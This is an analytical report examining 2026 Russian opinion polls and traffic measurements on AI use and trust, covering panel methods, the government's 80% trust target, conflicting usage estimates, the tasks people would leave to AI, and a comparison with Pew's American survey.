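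The share of AI users rose by 11.9 points, from 27.3% to 39.2%, and the share of regular users rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. Surveys that draw a fresh sample each time could show only these overall changes. New users could make up anywhere from 11.9% of the group, if no earlier user had stopped, to 39.2%, if every earlier user had stopped and different people had started. A panel gives the actual figure and can also show whether people who took up AI changed their opinions more than people who didn't, which is the best evidence, short of an experiment, that use affects trust.

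A panel also measures change more precisely. Someone who was calm about technology in the first wave will usually be calm in the second, so interviewing the same people removes part of the chance variation. The share of people unworried by the spread of technology rose by 3.1 points. With two fresh samples of 2,500, the margin of error on that difference would be about 2.7 points. A panel multiplies the margin by about √(1−ρ), where ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers. For ρ = 0.5 and 2,030 people, the margin is 2.1 points, and the rise looks real, if small.

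However, ROMIR asked about technology in general, without mentioning AI. ROMIR also reports that people now often treat AI as a synonym for information technology. If so, respondents in the second wave may have had AI in mind more than those in the first, which may explain part of the change in their answers. The first-wave item closest to trust was a five-point scale from distrust (1) to friendliness (5), on which "modern technologies" averaged about 3.35. ROMIR's summary of the second wave includes no new average for this item.

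The loss of the 18.8% who did not come back could also explain part of the reported increase. If the share of unworried people were 10 points lower among them than among those who stayed, leaving them out would raise the overall share by 0.188 × 10, or about 1.9 points, which is more than half of the increase. A questionnaire about AI may also prompt some people to try it, which would exaggerate the growth in use.

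ROMIR's president, Andrey Milekhin, argues that practical experience radically changes how people see AI's abilities and that "practice wins over myths". The evidence is that a growing share of people say, from their own experience, that AI is worse than humans at creative work and at producing new ideas.

This opinion was already common before most respondents had used AI. In the first wave, 58.1% considered AI inferior to people at creative work, but only 27.3% used it, so at least 30.8% must have held this view without using AI. Only 14.6% thought AI was better than people at creative work, while nearly twice as many, 27.3%, could not say. Much of the later increase therefore probably came from people forming an opinion for the first time rather than from people who had thought AI was better. ROMIR could settle this with its data on how individual respondents changed their answers, but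 its summary contains only totals.

If Milekhin is right, experience makes people both calmer about technology and more critical of what AI can do, but neither change is the same as trusting AI more or less.

### The government's target for trust

President Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy in October 2019 and amended it in February 2024. The amended version sets a target for citizens' trust in AI technologies of at least 80% in 2030, up from 55% in 2022. A steady rise of slightly more than 3 points a year would have brought the figure to about 67% or 68% in 2026.

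The strategy does not specify the question, the pollster or the possible answers. Kartasheva, in a comment for the broadcaster RBC, called trust a measurable parameter that helps people make decisions and adapt technologies to their users. But the measured level depends heavily on the method. If officials counted everyone in Ozon's survey who did not express distrust, the trust figure would rise from 61% to 90%. VCIOM's ethics poll could likewise yield 19% (AI everywhere) or 86% (AI in at least some areas). Depending on the method, the government could meet its target or miss it badly with no change in public opinion.

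For the same reason, only repeating the 2022 question can show an improvement on its 55% result. None of the five July surveys asked that question, so Ozon's figure is not evidence of an improvement.

A target also gives officials a reason to prefer whichever question produces the highest figure. The state owns VCIOM, which could make that preference easier to act on, although VCIOM also reported that 6% of people think AI can decide ethically, so it is not obviously trying to please anyone. Publishing the wording and the full distribution of answers every time would guard against this risk.

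Even if 80% of Russians really did trust AI, that might not help the government much in public administration, where it would most like to use AI itself. Only 13% of respondents trusted AI in public administration in VCIOM's 2024 poll. That figure could easily stay low even if people come to trust AI in general because it translates well and finds good recipes.

### Has trust risen, or only use?

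The most direct claim that trust is growing comes from Sber. In October 2026 CNews reported that a Sber survey had found that 70% of employees at companies using AI had come to trust the technology more over the past year. This is weaker evidence than asking the same question repeatedly over time, because people are bad at remembering what they used to think, and someone who now uses a tool every day may assume that they trusted it less before. The survey is decent evidence that many people at companies using AI feel more comfortable with it than they did, but it is a poor guide to the country as a whole because it covered only those companies.

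According to ANR-Lab, VCIOM found that the share of Russians who say they have heard of AI technologies and can explain them rose from 36% to 50% in two years. The share was 74% among people aged 18 to 24 and 57% among those aged 35 to 44. AI use has also grown.

People can use AI more without trusting it more. They can ask a chatbot for a recipe, or for a draft they intend to rewrite, without trusting it much, because mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. Employers may also introduce AI without asking staff whether they trust it.

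Growing use can even make trust appear to fall. If 50 out of 100 people trust AI, and those who trust it try it first, the first 27 users might include 24 who trust it, or 89%. Twelve more people then start using AI, and 7 of them trust it. Now 31 of the 39 users trust it, or 79%. Trust among users has dropped by 10 points although nobody changed their mind, and trust among all 100 people is still 50%. Surveys of AI users alone are therefore a bad way to track trust while use is spreading.

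These series suggest that use has risen a great deal and trust has probably risen little, if at all. Between 2023 and 2026 AI became far more capable and far more common in Russia, yet the share of adults who want it everywhere grew by one point. More people want labels on what AI makes, and more preferred a human to a chatbot in 2025 than in 2019. A small increase in trust is quite possible, since outright opposition and worry about technology both fell slightly, and none of the three series would detect a change of a few points in trust itself.

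## How many Russians use AI: self-reports and measured traffic

Estimates of how many Russians used AI in 2026 range from 11%, in the mobile operator Beeline's network data, to 78%, in VCIOM's June poll of internet users. Much of the gap disappears when the estimates cover the same people and period. VCIOM's results imply that 54–58% of all adults used AI at least once a month, and the audience-measurement company Mediascope recorded 55% of people over 12 doing so in September. Beeline's figure is harder to explain.

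### What internet users told VCIOM

VCIOM found that 78% of internet users had used neural networks in the past year and 19% had not. The other 3% presumably couldn't say. The 78% was up from 73% in the previous wave. VCIOM labels that wave "2025" but writes that the rise took half a year, so the earlier interviews probably took place around December. If that wave was as large as this one and both samples were random, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.1 points, so the 5-point rise is too large to be due to chance.

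Among those who had used AI, the share using it at least weekly rose from 51% to 58%. Weekly users therefore grew from 37% of internet users (0.73 × 0.51) to 45% (0.78 × 0.58). If that share had stayed at 51%, weekly users would have reached only 40% of internet users (0.78 × 0.51), so about 5 of the 8 points came from more frequent use. VCIOM also found that 58% of people with minimal digital skills had tried a neural network in the past year.

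According to VCIOM's summary, AI is a working tool for 33–58% of its users, a consultant for 25–39% and a personal assistant for 22–40%. These ranges almost certainly reflect differences between services, since they are far too wide to be margins of error, the release is about how services specialise, and РИА Новости reported the tasks separately for Alice AI and DeepSeek. If so, the share of users who call their service a working tool runs from 33% for one service to 58% for another, with the rest in between.

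The figure for AI users as a whole depends on which services have the lowest and highest shares. If Alice AI's share were 33% and DeepSeek's were 58%, the overall share would be much closer to 33%, because Alice AI has several times as many users.

Российская газета split VCIOM's range for AI as a working tool, 33–58%, into two findings, reporting that AI is a working tool for 33% and a consultant for 58%. It then gave the consultant's range, 25–39%, to the personal assistant and left out the assistant's real range. A reader would conclude that Russians mostly go to AI for advice, but VCIOM's summary puts the working tool first. The same article also printed the 2025 figure of 51% as a second result for 2026.

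### Beeline's one in nine

On 21 April RIA Novosti ran a headline saying that one Russian in nine uses AI. The figure came from Beeline's analytics service, which, according to www1.ru, used aggregated, anonymised data for the first quarter of 2026 rather than a survey.

The base is probably Beeline's own customers, scaled up to the country. Beeline has more than 44 million subscribers, according to a presentation by its contractor red_mad_robot (2026), and a ninth of them is about 4.9 million. The published account doesn't define "use" either. It could mean opening a chatbot once in three months or making some minimum number of visits.

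A mobile operator can usually see which sites and apps a phone connects to over its network, but not what the customer types. Its count therefore doesn't depend on people's memory or honesty, but it misses a lot of AI use on other networks. When Irina, the invented bookkeeper from Tula, asks Alice AI about a recipe at home, her phone is on Wi-Fi, and the request goes through her broadband provider. Her questions about tax deadlines go through the office network, so she could use AI every working day without her mobile operator recording it.

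VPNs hide even more use. ChatGPT had a 7% share in Beeline's data, and if that means 7% of AI users, it is about 0.8% of everyone counted (0.07 × 0.11). Sostav.ru's *Почти 50 млн россиян еженедельно пользуются нейросетями* (2026) reported an estimate by geoboost, a firm that tracks how visible brands are in AI answers, that 8.2 million people use ChatGPT weekly, or nearly 7% of people over 12. Geoboost's estimate is for a later period, and its correction for channels that meters can't measure may be too large, but an eightfold difference is hard to explain without VPNs.

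Beeline's age profile looks odd too. Its most active users were 35 to 55, whereas geoboost found that people under 25 are 17% of the population over 12 and 43% of AI's daily audience. Beeline is probably the one that is wrong here, because an operator knows the age of whoever signed the contract, and parents often sign for their children. (It also found that 57% of users were men, which the same problem could distort.)

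### What Mediascope measures

Mediascope measures audiences for Russian advertisers. It uses a panel of people who have agreed to have software on their devices that records which sites and apps they open, and it scales the results up to the population. This method doesn't depend on people's memory, and the software can keep recording when someone switches from home Wi-Fi to the mobile network.

Sostav.ru reported that, measured by this method, 55% of people over 12 used AI services in September 2026, more than double the share a year earlier. On an average day, 12% used them. Alice AI reached 48% of the population that month, DeepSeek 11% and GigaChat 5%. ChatGPT was outside the top three, so its measured reach was presumably no more than 5%.

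During the month, 55% of the population used an AI service, and 48%, or 59 million people, used Alice AI. Only 7% used an AI service without using Alice AI, so the size of the measured audience depends heavily on one product. Nikita Khudov, geoboost's chief executive, attributes Alice AI's reach to Yandex putting the chat into its search engine and browser. He considers its users' habit weaker than that of ChatGPT users, because they make about five requests a week, compared with 25 messages a week for ChatGPT users worldwide.

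Mediascope counted only the sites and mobile apps of AI services, not chatbots inside messengers such as Telegram or the AI answers that search engines show above their links. Including those answers would raise the total, perhaps by a lot, but it would also count people who were only searching for something like a bus timetable. Mediascope probably also undercounted use on work computers, because employers rarely let staff install a traffic meter.

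Companies' own counts tend to be higher. Ведомости's *Еженедельное число пользователей «Алисы AI» достигло 41 млн человек* (2026) gave Alice AI 41 million weekly users in September, a third more than geoboost's 30.9 million. One likely reason is that services sometimes count a person who uses both a phone and a laptop as two users.

It can also be unclear whom measured data covers. In September, НИА Нижний Новгород's *Клиенты Билайна стали проводить в нейросетях на 23% больше времени* (2026) reported that Beeline's customers spend an average of 46 minutes a day with AI services. Mediascope says that AI takes up 1.3% of the time Russians spend online. The 46 minutes must be the average for customers who use AI, because if both figures described everyone, people would be online for about 59 hours a day (46/0.013 minutes).

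### Converting 78% of internet users into a share of all adults

If *c* is the share of adults who use the internet, and *u* is the share of everyone else who uses AI, the figure for all adults is

0.78 × *c* + *u* × (1 − *c*)

Since *u* is close to zero, the second term can be ignored. The closest official figure to *c* is from ИСИЭЗ НИУ ВШЭ, which found that 92% of households were connected in 2025, up 1.5 points in a year. That is probably a little too high for individuals. If *c* is 92%, then 72% of all adults used AI in the past year, and if it is 85%, a low-end guess, the share is 66%.

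The time period matters more. Of the people who had used AI, 58% used it weekly and another 23% one to three times a month. People who used AI at least monthly therefore make up 81% of those who had ever used it, 63% of internet users (0.78 × 0.81), and 54–58% of all adults.

VCIOM's estimate is close to Mediascope's 55%, even though VCIOM asked people about their use and Mediascope measured activity on their devices. The agreement is partly coincidental, because Mediascope measured use three months later, in a fast-growing market. If its audience doubled at a steady rate over the year, its figure for June was about 46%, and VCIOM's estimate was 8 to 12 points higher. Messenger bots and office computers could explain the gap, as could a panel of respondents who spend more time online than most people.

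Geoboost's estimate doesn't help in choosing between the two, because it takes the overall size of the market from VCIOM and Mediascope. It puts weekly use at 40% of people over 12, in the middle of the 38–42% of adults that VCIOM's answers imply, but this agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### From eight in ten to one in nine

| What the figure describes | Share |
|---|---|
| Internet users who used AI in the past year (VCIOM, June) | 78% |
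| The same, as a share of all adults | 66–72% |
| All adults who used AI at least monthly (from VCIOM, June) | 54–58% |
| People over 12 who used an AI site or app in a month (Mediascope, September) | 55% |
| The same, projected back to mid-February | about 37% |
| People over 12 who used one on an average day (Mediascope, September) | 12% |
| Russians who use AI (Beeline, first quarter) | 11% |

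Changing the base lowers VCIOM's figure by 6 to 12 points, and changing the period from a year to a month lowers it by roughly another 13. Beeline's data are also older. Again assuming steady growth, projecting Mediascope's 55% back seven months gives about 37% for the middle of the first quarter.

That still leaves a gap between 37% and 11%, and Beeline has not published its definition of an AI user. If it counted anyone who opened an AI service at least once during the quarter, it missed at least two-thirds of them. Wi-Fi and VPN use could explain this, but that is a large share to miss. Alternatively, Beeline may have counted only people who used AI often. Mediascope's daily audience, projected back in the same way, would have been about 8% in February, so 11% would fit a count of fairly regular users.

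Beeline's 11% and Mediascope's 12% are seven months apart, and the published account of Beeline's study does not mention daily use. The two figures together therefore do not establish that one in nine Russians uses AI daily.

The growth rates also differ. Mediascope's monthly audience more than doubled in a year, while VCIOM's figure for weekly use rose by about a fifth in half a year, a pace that would give less than 50% over a full year. VCIOM's answers imply that 32–34% of adults were already using AI weekly around December 2025, when Mediascope's meter would have shown about 33% using it *monthly*. So either VCIOM's respondents overstated their use in 2025 or the meter missed much more of it then. The second explanation seems likelier to account for most of the difference, because the meter counts someone who moves from a messenger bot to Alice AI's app as a new user.

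Data from the independent pollster Levada give some support to the first explanation. Levada Center's *Use of the Internet, social networks, messengers, artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that almost one in five respondents used AI in March 2025. VCIOM's December figure is equivalent to 62–67% of all adults. Use grew quickly during those nine months, and people who tried a chatbot once may have told Levada that they don't use AI but told VCIOM that they had used it in the past year. Even so, growth and wording would have to have very large effects to triple the figure.

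Wording matters because Russians don't treat "AI" and "neural network" as synonyms. In September 2024, people using Yandex's browser searched for "neiroset" (neural network) 3.8 million times and for "artificial intelligence" 798,000 times, according to HSE's institute. A question about neural networks probably makes respondents think of chatbots and image generators, while "AI" can include a bank's fraud filter or a film recommendation. This broader meaning may be why 19% of internet users told VCIOM in June that they interact with AI almost constantly, as the news agency Prime reported.

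### Polls that overshoot the meters

Claims about daily use are the easiest to check. The audience on an average day includes everyone who uses AI daily, plus some occasional users. Mediascope put that audience at 12% of people over 12, so at most 12% can be daily users of the services it counts.

Polls give much higher figures for daily use. CNews' *24% опрошенных россиян используют нейросети ежедневно* (2026) reports a June survey by the financial marketplace Vyberu.ru in which 24% of respondents said they used neural networks daily. Ozon's October figure was 32%. Some of those people may use bots or search answers that Mediascope leaves out, but people who use a chatbot on most working days may also exaggerate and say "daily". If Mediascope's 12% daily figure is roughly right and 40% of the population uses AI in a given week, the typical weekly user uses it on about two days out of seven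 (12 × 7/40 = 2.1).

The largest mismatch is in an October poll by the research company NAFI, which questioned 1,600 working Russians online. Kommersant reported that 80% used Alice AI, 67% ChatGPT, 58% GigaChat and 41% DeepSeek. Russia has roughly 74 million people in work, so 58% would be about 43 million GigaChat users. Geoboost puts GigaChat's weekly audience at 5.7 million, even after correcting for channels the meters miss. The gap is about sevenfold, far too large to be explained by workers using AI more than pensioners do, or by some respondents perhaps counting a service they tried once. The sample was probably full of AI enthusiasts, or NAFI may have asked only people who already used AI at work.

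Surveys agree better when their percentages describe the same group. The advertising arm of the mobile operator MTS found that 56% of its respondents used neural networks regularly and the other 44% had tried them a few times out of curiosity. Everyone in these results had therefore used AI, although the headline of the Открытые системы report, *70% россиян используют бесплатные ИИ-решения* (2026), refers to "Russians". The 56% is close to the figure in VCIOM's poll, where 58% of AI users used it weekly.

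In October Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said that 93% of young Russians use AI, according to РИА Новости. Geoboost's numbers imply that about 27% of people under 25 use it on a given day (10.6 × 0.43/0.17), compared with 7% of everyone older. Both figures can be right if most young people use AI only occasionally.

### Is use evidence of trust?

It is weak evidence. In VCIOM's poll, 78% of internet users had used AI in the past year, but only 64% expected it to bring them more benefit than harm. At least 78 + 36 − 100 = 14% of internet users must have used it without expecting to come out ahead. (19% expected more harm, and the rest took neither side.)

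A tool that people distrust can still be worth using. Suppose a chatbot drafts letters that would take 20 minutes to write, half of its drafts are usable, and asking for a draft and checking it takes 6 minutes. Using it saves 0.5 × 20 − 6 = 4 minutes per letter on average, so even a person who expects it to fail half the time should use it. The same person would be foolish to take a diagnosis from it, because they can't check one in 6 minutes and a missed error could do them far more harm than lost time.

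The way Alice AI is distributed further weakens the link between use and trust. Many of its 59 million monthly users came across it because Yandex placed it where they were already searching, so they didn't have to trust it enough to seek it out. Mediascope counts anyone who asks it even one question a month.

People tend to drop tools that keep failing them, so the shift towards weekly use in VCIOM's poll is better evidence of trust than the rise from 73% to 78%. In NAFI's survey, 66% said they delegated more work tasks to AI than before. This also suggests growing confidence, at least for those tasks and among the survey's enthusiastic respondents.

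In November, CNews published a poll by the agency Faves Communications in which 68% trusted the AI answers in search results, up from 43% in 2025. That rise is much larger than any change in the national series. It could be real and may have come from use, because people see these answers constantly and can easily check them through the links below. It could also come from a change in who answered, which a single agency's poll can't rule out. Mediascope doesn't include this kind of AI in its measure of use.

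Purchases are a better test of trust than visits, because a bad recommendation costs money. According to Sostav.ru, 45% of the people in geoboost's study had bought something on AI's advice at least once, 5% did so regularly, and 96% double-checked its recommendations. If all three percentages have the same base, at least 41% had bought on AI's advice and also checked its recommendations. At most 4% took its recommendations without checking, though people who check advice about purchases may well not check it when less is at stake, as with a recipe.

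## Which tasks and decisions Russians would leave to AI

In the 2026 polls that named a task, the clearest pattern is that hardly anyone wants AI to act alone, even in trivial matters. Willingness to use AI does not fall steadily as the stakes rise. For example, 74% of respondents would take information about deposits from a bank robot, but only about a third would hand their routine paperwork to AI, although the wording of the questions explains much of that gap.

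### Routine work and correspondence

On 13 October, Mail, the technology company VK's email service, announced that a third of Russians would trust AI with routine tasks at work and in their personal affairs. According to CNews' *Исследование Mail* (2026), people most wanted help with finding files and data (22%), reminders about personal matters (15%) and sorting messages and letters (11%).

Those three shares add up to 48%. If each respondent picked one task, nearly half named something for AI to do, and the headline figure excludes some of them. The headline's figure of a third may be the sum of file search (22%) and mail sorting (11%), because the business site rb.ru described the routine work as documents and correspondence.

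Mail probably surveyed mostly its own users, since 30% of respondents said they keep track of their tasks in email. The three most popular tasks are also all features that an email service could add.

A third is not the upper limit for AI at work. In November, Sostav.ru reported that one Russian in three already used AI for work tasks, mostly to collect and analyse data. Many people who use AI for a report might still refuse to "entrust" their routine to it if they think that means no longer checking its work. Most of Mail's respondents were not ready to give up control of their affairs completely.

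Mail and its technology site Hi-Tech Mail surveyed 1,765 people in October. The respondents used AI for work but preferred not to trust it with personal information or communication with people close to them, according to the newspaper Vechernyaya Moskva.

A survey by VK's social network Odnoklassniki and the science site Nauka Mail measured people's reluctance to leave personal messages to AI. More than 2,700 people answered on Nauka Mail in October, Lenta.ru reported. Of these, 47% wanted people to write their own messages without AI, 34% accepted AI that corrects or improves the text, 10% would send a message written by AI if they had checked it, and fewer than 1% accepted fully automatic replies.

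Many respondents may feel that a generated message shows less care, which could explain the 47%. Fear of errors is an unlikely reason, because a clumsy message to a friend rarely does lasting harm. In the same poll, 36% said it didn't matter how someone had made a greeting, because attention was what counted. The most common worry about AI was fraud and impersonation (21%), which may also put people off automatic replies sent in their name.

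### Household tasks and schoolwork

Kortros, a property developer, asked 1,500 Russians which domestic chores they would give to AI. CNews reported on 3 September that people were more willing to let it plan and monitor chores than do them. Their examples were reminding them to pay bills, planning menus and controlling a smart home. This may reflect the products available more than trust, since few people have a robot that can clean a kitchen. In Rambler&Co's July ranking of uses, too, more people put planning first than put household tasks first.

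Kortros also found that 66% of its respondents already used AI for household matters, 13% regularly and 53% now and then. VCIOM's June poll implies that 66–72% of all adults had used AI for any purpose in the past year, so Kortros's figure could hold nationally only if nearly all of them had used it for household matters. Kortros's respondents were probably keener on AI than most Russians. As a developer, Kortros also has a commercial reason to welcome interest in smart homes.

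Parents seem even more open to using AI for schoolwork. According to the news agency Prime, an October poll found that only one in five would not let AI help a child with lessons at all. The other four-fifths were willing "to one degree or another", which could mean anything from having it explain a single equation to having it supervise homework every evening.

### Bank robots

In May, VTB, a large state-controlled bank, asked about 1,500 people aged 18 to 65 whether they would deal with a humanoid robot in a branch. Almost 80% said they would, according to www1.ru's *Without human involvement*. 74% would take information about deposits from it, 61% would report fraud to it and 57% would use it to open an account or order a card. But 34% would not trust it with a loan or mortgage, and 47% would not want it to handle a complaint.

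The last two figures are the shares who refused, so they can't be ranked directly against the first three. At most 66% would accept a robot for a loan and at most 53% for a complaint. Some people probably had no opinion, which would make the true shares lower. If everyone had an opinion, more people would let a robot process their mortgage (66%) than order them a card (57%), which is hard to believe.

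More people wanted a human to handle a complaint than a mortgage application, which is surprising because a mortgage is usually worth far more than whatever the customer is complaining about. One plausible reason is that banks already decide many loans with scoring software, and a clerk only passes on the result. A complaint often begins when a standard procedure has gone wrong, and the customer wants someone who can make an exception.

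Most respondents were imagining the experience, since only 9% had ever met a robot consultant. More said androids would lower their trust in a bank (22%) than raise it (14%), while 52% said androids would make no difference.

РИА Новости reported that 62% of respondents in Rambler&Co's September survey saw a benefit in AI built into familiar services, where it could help with a bank transaction, an application for state services, a delivery or a taxi. Because the answer groups these tasks together, it doesn't show whether people view using AI for banking differently from using it to order a taxi.

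### Health, money and private life

Ozon's October survey asked where people would *not* use AI. More than 1,000 people aged 18 to 55 took part and could give several answers. RT reported these refusals:

- personal and life questions: 35%
- health and medicine: 34%
- large purchases and financial questions: 33%
- relationships and family: 33%

RT summarised this as Russians preferring to deal with health, finances and private life themselves. The figures don't support that statement about Russians in general, because only about a third of respondents ruled out AI in each area, although some of the others may simply not have ticked the box.

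At the other extreme, 11% would use AI for anything. The shares ruling out each of these four areas add up to 135%. If the other 89% all ruled out at least one area, they ruled out about one and a half each on average (135/89). Most of them would therefore have ruled out one or two areas, and they differed about which.

When asked what kept them from using AI for personal purposes, 30% of respondents cited the privacy of their data, another 30% said they didn't need such help, and 21% preferred to consult real people. Only 16% distrusted the quality of the answers.

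Nearly half of the respondents (49%) also said faster decisions were one of AI's advantages. People can use AI to reach a decision and still want to make it themselves.

### What "92% trust AI's advice" means

In August the online survey service Anketolog recorded the year's highest trust figure in a survey of more than 1,800 people. REGIONS.ru, citing TASS, reported that 92% of users trusted the recommendations of neural networks and 53% regularly acted on them.

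The 92% is a share of users, so its meaning depends on who counts as a user. According to the weekly Argumenty Nedeli, 37% of Anketolog's respondents turned to AI for advice. If the survey's percentages are shares of that group, about 34% of all respondents trusted AI's recommendations (0.92 × 37). The 53% who regularly followed them would be about 20% of all respondents (0.53 × 37), or one in five rather than "every second person".

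The result is very different if Anketolog meant the wider group of everyone who had used AI in the past year. If that group is 66–72% of adults, 92% of them is 61–66% of all adults.

Another Anketolog result suggests that at least some of the percentages are shares of only some respondents. Anketolog reports that 45% had turned to AI for psychological support, while 37% had asked it for advice. If both were shares of all respondents, more people would have sought psychological support than advice of any kind. That is possible if respondents considered the two separate, but it seems more likely that the 45% is a share of a smaller group.

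The share of people who trust AI advice is higher among current users than among everyone who has tried it, because people who get bad advice tend to stop asking. Suppose 60 people try asking AI for advice. Forty find it reliable and carry on, while 16 of the other 20 give up. Of the 44 remaining users, 40 (91%) trust the advice, compared with 67% of everyone who tried it.

In November HSE published a figure covering a broader group of people. According to CNews, 41% of Russians considered AI's influence positive, almost four times as many as considered it harmful. In its headline, CNews attributed the favourable view to people who had used AI. HSE asked about AI's influence and Anketolog asked about its advice, so the difference in groups does not fully explain the gap between HSE's 41% and Anketolog's 92%.

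The wording of a question can lower the figure even among users. BFM radio reported that an October survey by the marketing agency Yarko and the financial marketplace Vyberu.ru found 31% of users inclined to believe AI's recommendations of goods and services, while 21% trusted bloggers more. It is harder to express trust in AI when comparing it with another source than when answering a question about AI alone, because someone who generally trusts both could have chosen either.

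The 53% who regularly act on AI's advice are better evidence than the 92%, because the 53% comes from a question about behaviour. Only 31% had bought a product or service on AI's recommendation, and about 8% had abandoned a large purchase after consulting it. If the 53% and the 31% have the same base, at least 22% of that base regularly followed AI's advice without ever buying anything on its recommendation. Much of the advice they followed was presumably about smaller matters, such as what to cook.

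But people also used AI for serious subjects. Health was the most common topic for 13%, while 7% named choosing goods and comparing prices. In a personal crisis, 24% would rather ask a neural network for advice, and 18% would go to friends or specialists. Anketolog's respondents were comfortable with AI, probably more so than the rest of the country.

### Conditions: control, culture and price

The Odnoklassniki poll shows unusually clearly how much human control matters, because the task stays the same while AI's role grows. People who would send an AI-written message after checking it would presumably also let AI correct their own. On that assumption, about 45% would let AI edit their messages (34 + 10 + just under 1), about 11% would send a message AI wrote if they had checked it, and fewer than 1% would send one unchecked.

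Among respondents, 47% wanted a compulsory label on photographs that AI had created or substantially changed, and 14% wanted one only if the result looked like a real photograph.

In Rambler&Co's September survey of about 2,000 visitors to its sites, 30% said they would certainly give up a neural network that didn't understand Russian culture, mentality and life, and 26% said they probably would. But one respondent in three did not use AI at all. If all of these non-users were among the 56%, only 23% of respondents were AI users who would certainly or probably give it up.

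The question also leaves out what people would gain by staying. People who use DeepSeek for texts and data probably care more about quality than about knowledge of Russian life. Of Rambler&Co's respondents, 53% were willing to use a Russian service if it was as good as foreign ones, and this group could amount to most of those who use AI.

In November, the research company Magram MR, Nauka Mail and HSE reported that 50% of people used AI regularly and that 65% of users said it made them work faster, according to CNews. Yet most Russians were unwilling to pay for educational products or creative works made with AI, Kommersant reported.

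This seems to conflict with a June survey, reported by FederalPress, in which 55% were ready to pay for AI subscriptions, at an average of 2,176 roubles a month, with members of Generation Z prepared to pay up to 3,493. But a subscription buys the tool itself, and buyers might expect to make a course with that tool for nothing. Refusing to pay for a course made with AI could therefore reflect confidence in AI as easily as distrust. People also find it easier to say they would pay than to pay, and in the MTS poll 70% used free services.

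### Do higher stakes mean less willingness?

The order of tasks in this table is approximate, since a complaint or a family problem can matter a great deal or very little.

| Task | Organiser and month | Who answered | Accept or use | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine paperwork and reminders | Mail, October | probably Mail users | about 33% | – |
| Household matters | Kortros, September | 1,500 people | 66% | – |
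| Personal messages, AI corrects | Odnoklassniki and Nauka Mail, October | over 2,700 site visitors | about 45% | 47% |
| Personal messages, AI replies alone | the same | the same | under 1% | – |
| Information on deposits | VTB, May | about 1,500 people aged 18–65 | 74% | – |
| Opening an account or ordering a card | VTB, May | the same | 57% | – |
| Reporting fraud | VTB, May | the same | 61% | – |
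| Handling a complaint | VTB, May | the same | – | 47% |
| Loan or mortgage | VTB, May | the same | – | 34% |
| Relationships and family | Ozon, October | over 1,000 people aged 18–55 | – | 33% |
| Large purchases and finance | Ozon, October | the same | – | 33% |
| Health and medicine | Ozon, October | the same | – | 34% |
| Psychological support | Anketolog, August | over 1,800 people, base possibly users only | 45% | – |

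Acceptance does not fall from the top of the table to the bottom, nor does refusal rise, and one of the two highest refusal figures is for personal messages. But each organiser asked different people a different question, so the table can't rule out that the stakes affect people's answers. Comparisons within one survey are a better test because the sponsor and respondents stay the same.

The surveys give mixed results. Sber's 2025 wave fits the idea best, because far more people accepted AI in online shops than in medicine, although insurance came lowest. In VTB's poll, acceptance is 17 points lower for opening an account than for hearing about deposits, a far larger gap than chance would explain in a random sample of that size. The same poll's results on complaints and mortgages contradict the idea. The shares refusing AI on Ozon's four subjects are within 2 points of each other, less than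 the margin of error of about 3 points on each. All four subjects are serious, so Ozon's list has no easy task to compare them with.

Surveys on the same subject can produce very different results. VTB found that 74% were willing to get deposit information from a robot, while Sber found that only 38% did not object to AI in banks. VTB asked about one harmless task, while Sber asked about a whole industry, which may have made respondents think of anything from a balance enquiry to a refused loan. Self-interest is a poor explanation for the gap, since both sponsors are banks that stand to gain from automation.

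Results also depend on whether a pollster asks what people would accept or what they would refuse. Irina, the invented bookkeeper, might tick "recipes" on a list of uses she would accept and "health" on a list of those she would refuse. Tax deadlines would appear on neither list, although she asks AI about them every month. In Sber's survey, 35% accepted AI in medicine, while 34% ruled it out in Ozon's. If the two samples were comparable, about 31% did neither. A headline writer could report that 35% of Russians would accept AI in medicine or that 66% would not rule it out.

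Sponsors probably influence the pattern mainly by choosing which tasks to ask about. Mail asked about correspondence, Kortros about the home and VTB about bank branches, so results for different tasks in the table often also come from surveys with different sponsors, samples and wording.

The demand for human control is more consistent. Almost nobody accepted automatic replies to personal messages, and only 2% in the November poll by Sber and Rambler&Co, reported by CNews, would let AI decide important matters alone. In VCIOM's survey, 82% wanted AI only to suggest options. Stakes seem to affect whether people want AI's help more than whether they want it to act alone, which almost nobody wants even when the stakes are low.

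A pollster could separate the two effects by describing the same task, such as a bank refund, to every respondent and randomly varying the amount and whether an employee checks the result.

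## Russian answers beside American and other foreign ones

Russians worry much less about AI than Americans do. When VCIOM repeated an American questionnaire in Russia, 25% of internet users were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% of Americans. Differences in sampling and timing can't explain a gap that large. But Americans are among the world's most worried people about AI, so Russians look calmer beside them than beside most other nations.

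### The questions VCIOM copied from Pew

VCIOM published the comparison on 22 June 2026 under a title that translates as "AI that alarms (Americans) and inspires (Russians)". It took the questions from the Pew Research Center, a non-profit polling organisation in Washington. The American figures match those in Pew Research Center (2025), which reports the full results of a survey Pew conducted on 9–15 June 2025.

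| Answer | Russia, May 2026 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 21% | 10% |
| More concerned than excited | 25% | 50% |
| Both equally | 47% | 37% |
| AI's benefits for society are high | 41% | 25% |
| AI's risks for society are high | 52% | 57% |
| I interact with AI almost constantly | 19% | 5% |
| I have heard a lot about AI | 59% | 47% |
| AI should play a big role in finding financial crimes | 61% | 35% |
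| AI should play no role in governing the country | 59% | 60% |
| No role in choosing jurors | 38% | 47% |
| No role in religious matters | 73% | 73% |
| I'd think less of a candidate whose speech AI wrote | 68% | 71% |
| I'd think less of a news article AI wrote | 45% | 56% |
| I'd feel worse about a treatment AI recommended | 44% | 45% |

Only one figure in Argumenty Nedeli differs from Pew's. The newspaper reported that 37% of Americans felt both equally, while Pew found 38%, a difference too small to matter.

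VCIOM's title exaggerates Russians' enthusiasm. Only a fifth of respondents were mainly excited, slightly more were mainly concerned, and nearly half had mixed feelings.

### How comparable the samples are

VCIOM surveyed 1,600 members of its standing panel, VCIOM-Online, on 9–10 May, according to Prime. VCIOM recruits the panel during its daily telephone poll of randomly dialled mobile numbers, according to its journal, so this was a probability sample. VCIOM's July poll on use was also online and probably drew on the same panel. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) is based on answers from 5,023 members of a panel that Pew recruits from a random sample of home addresses. They answered online or by telephone.

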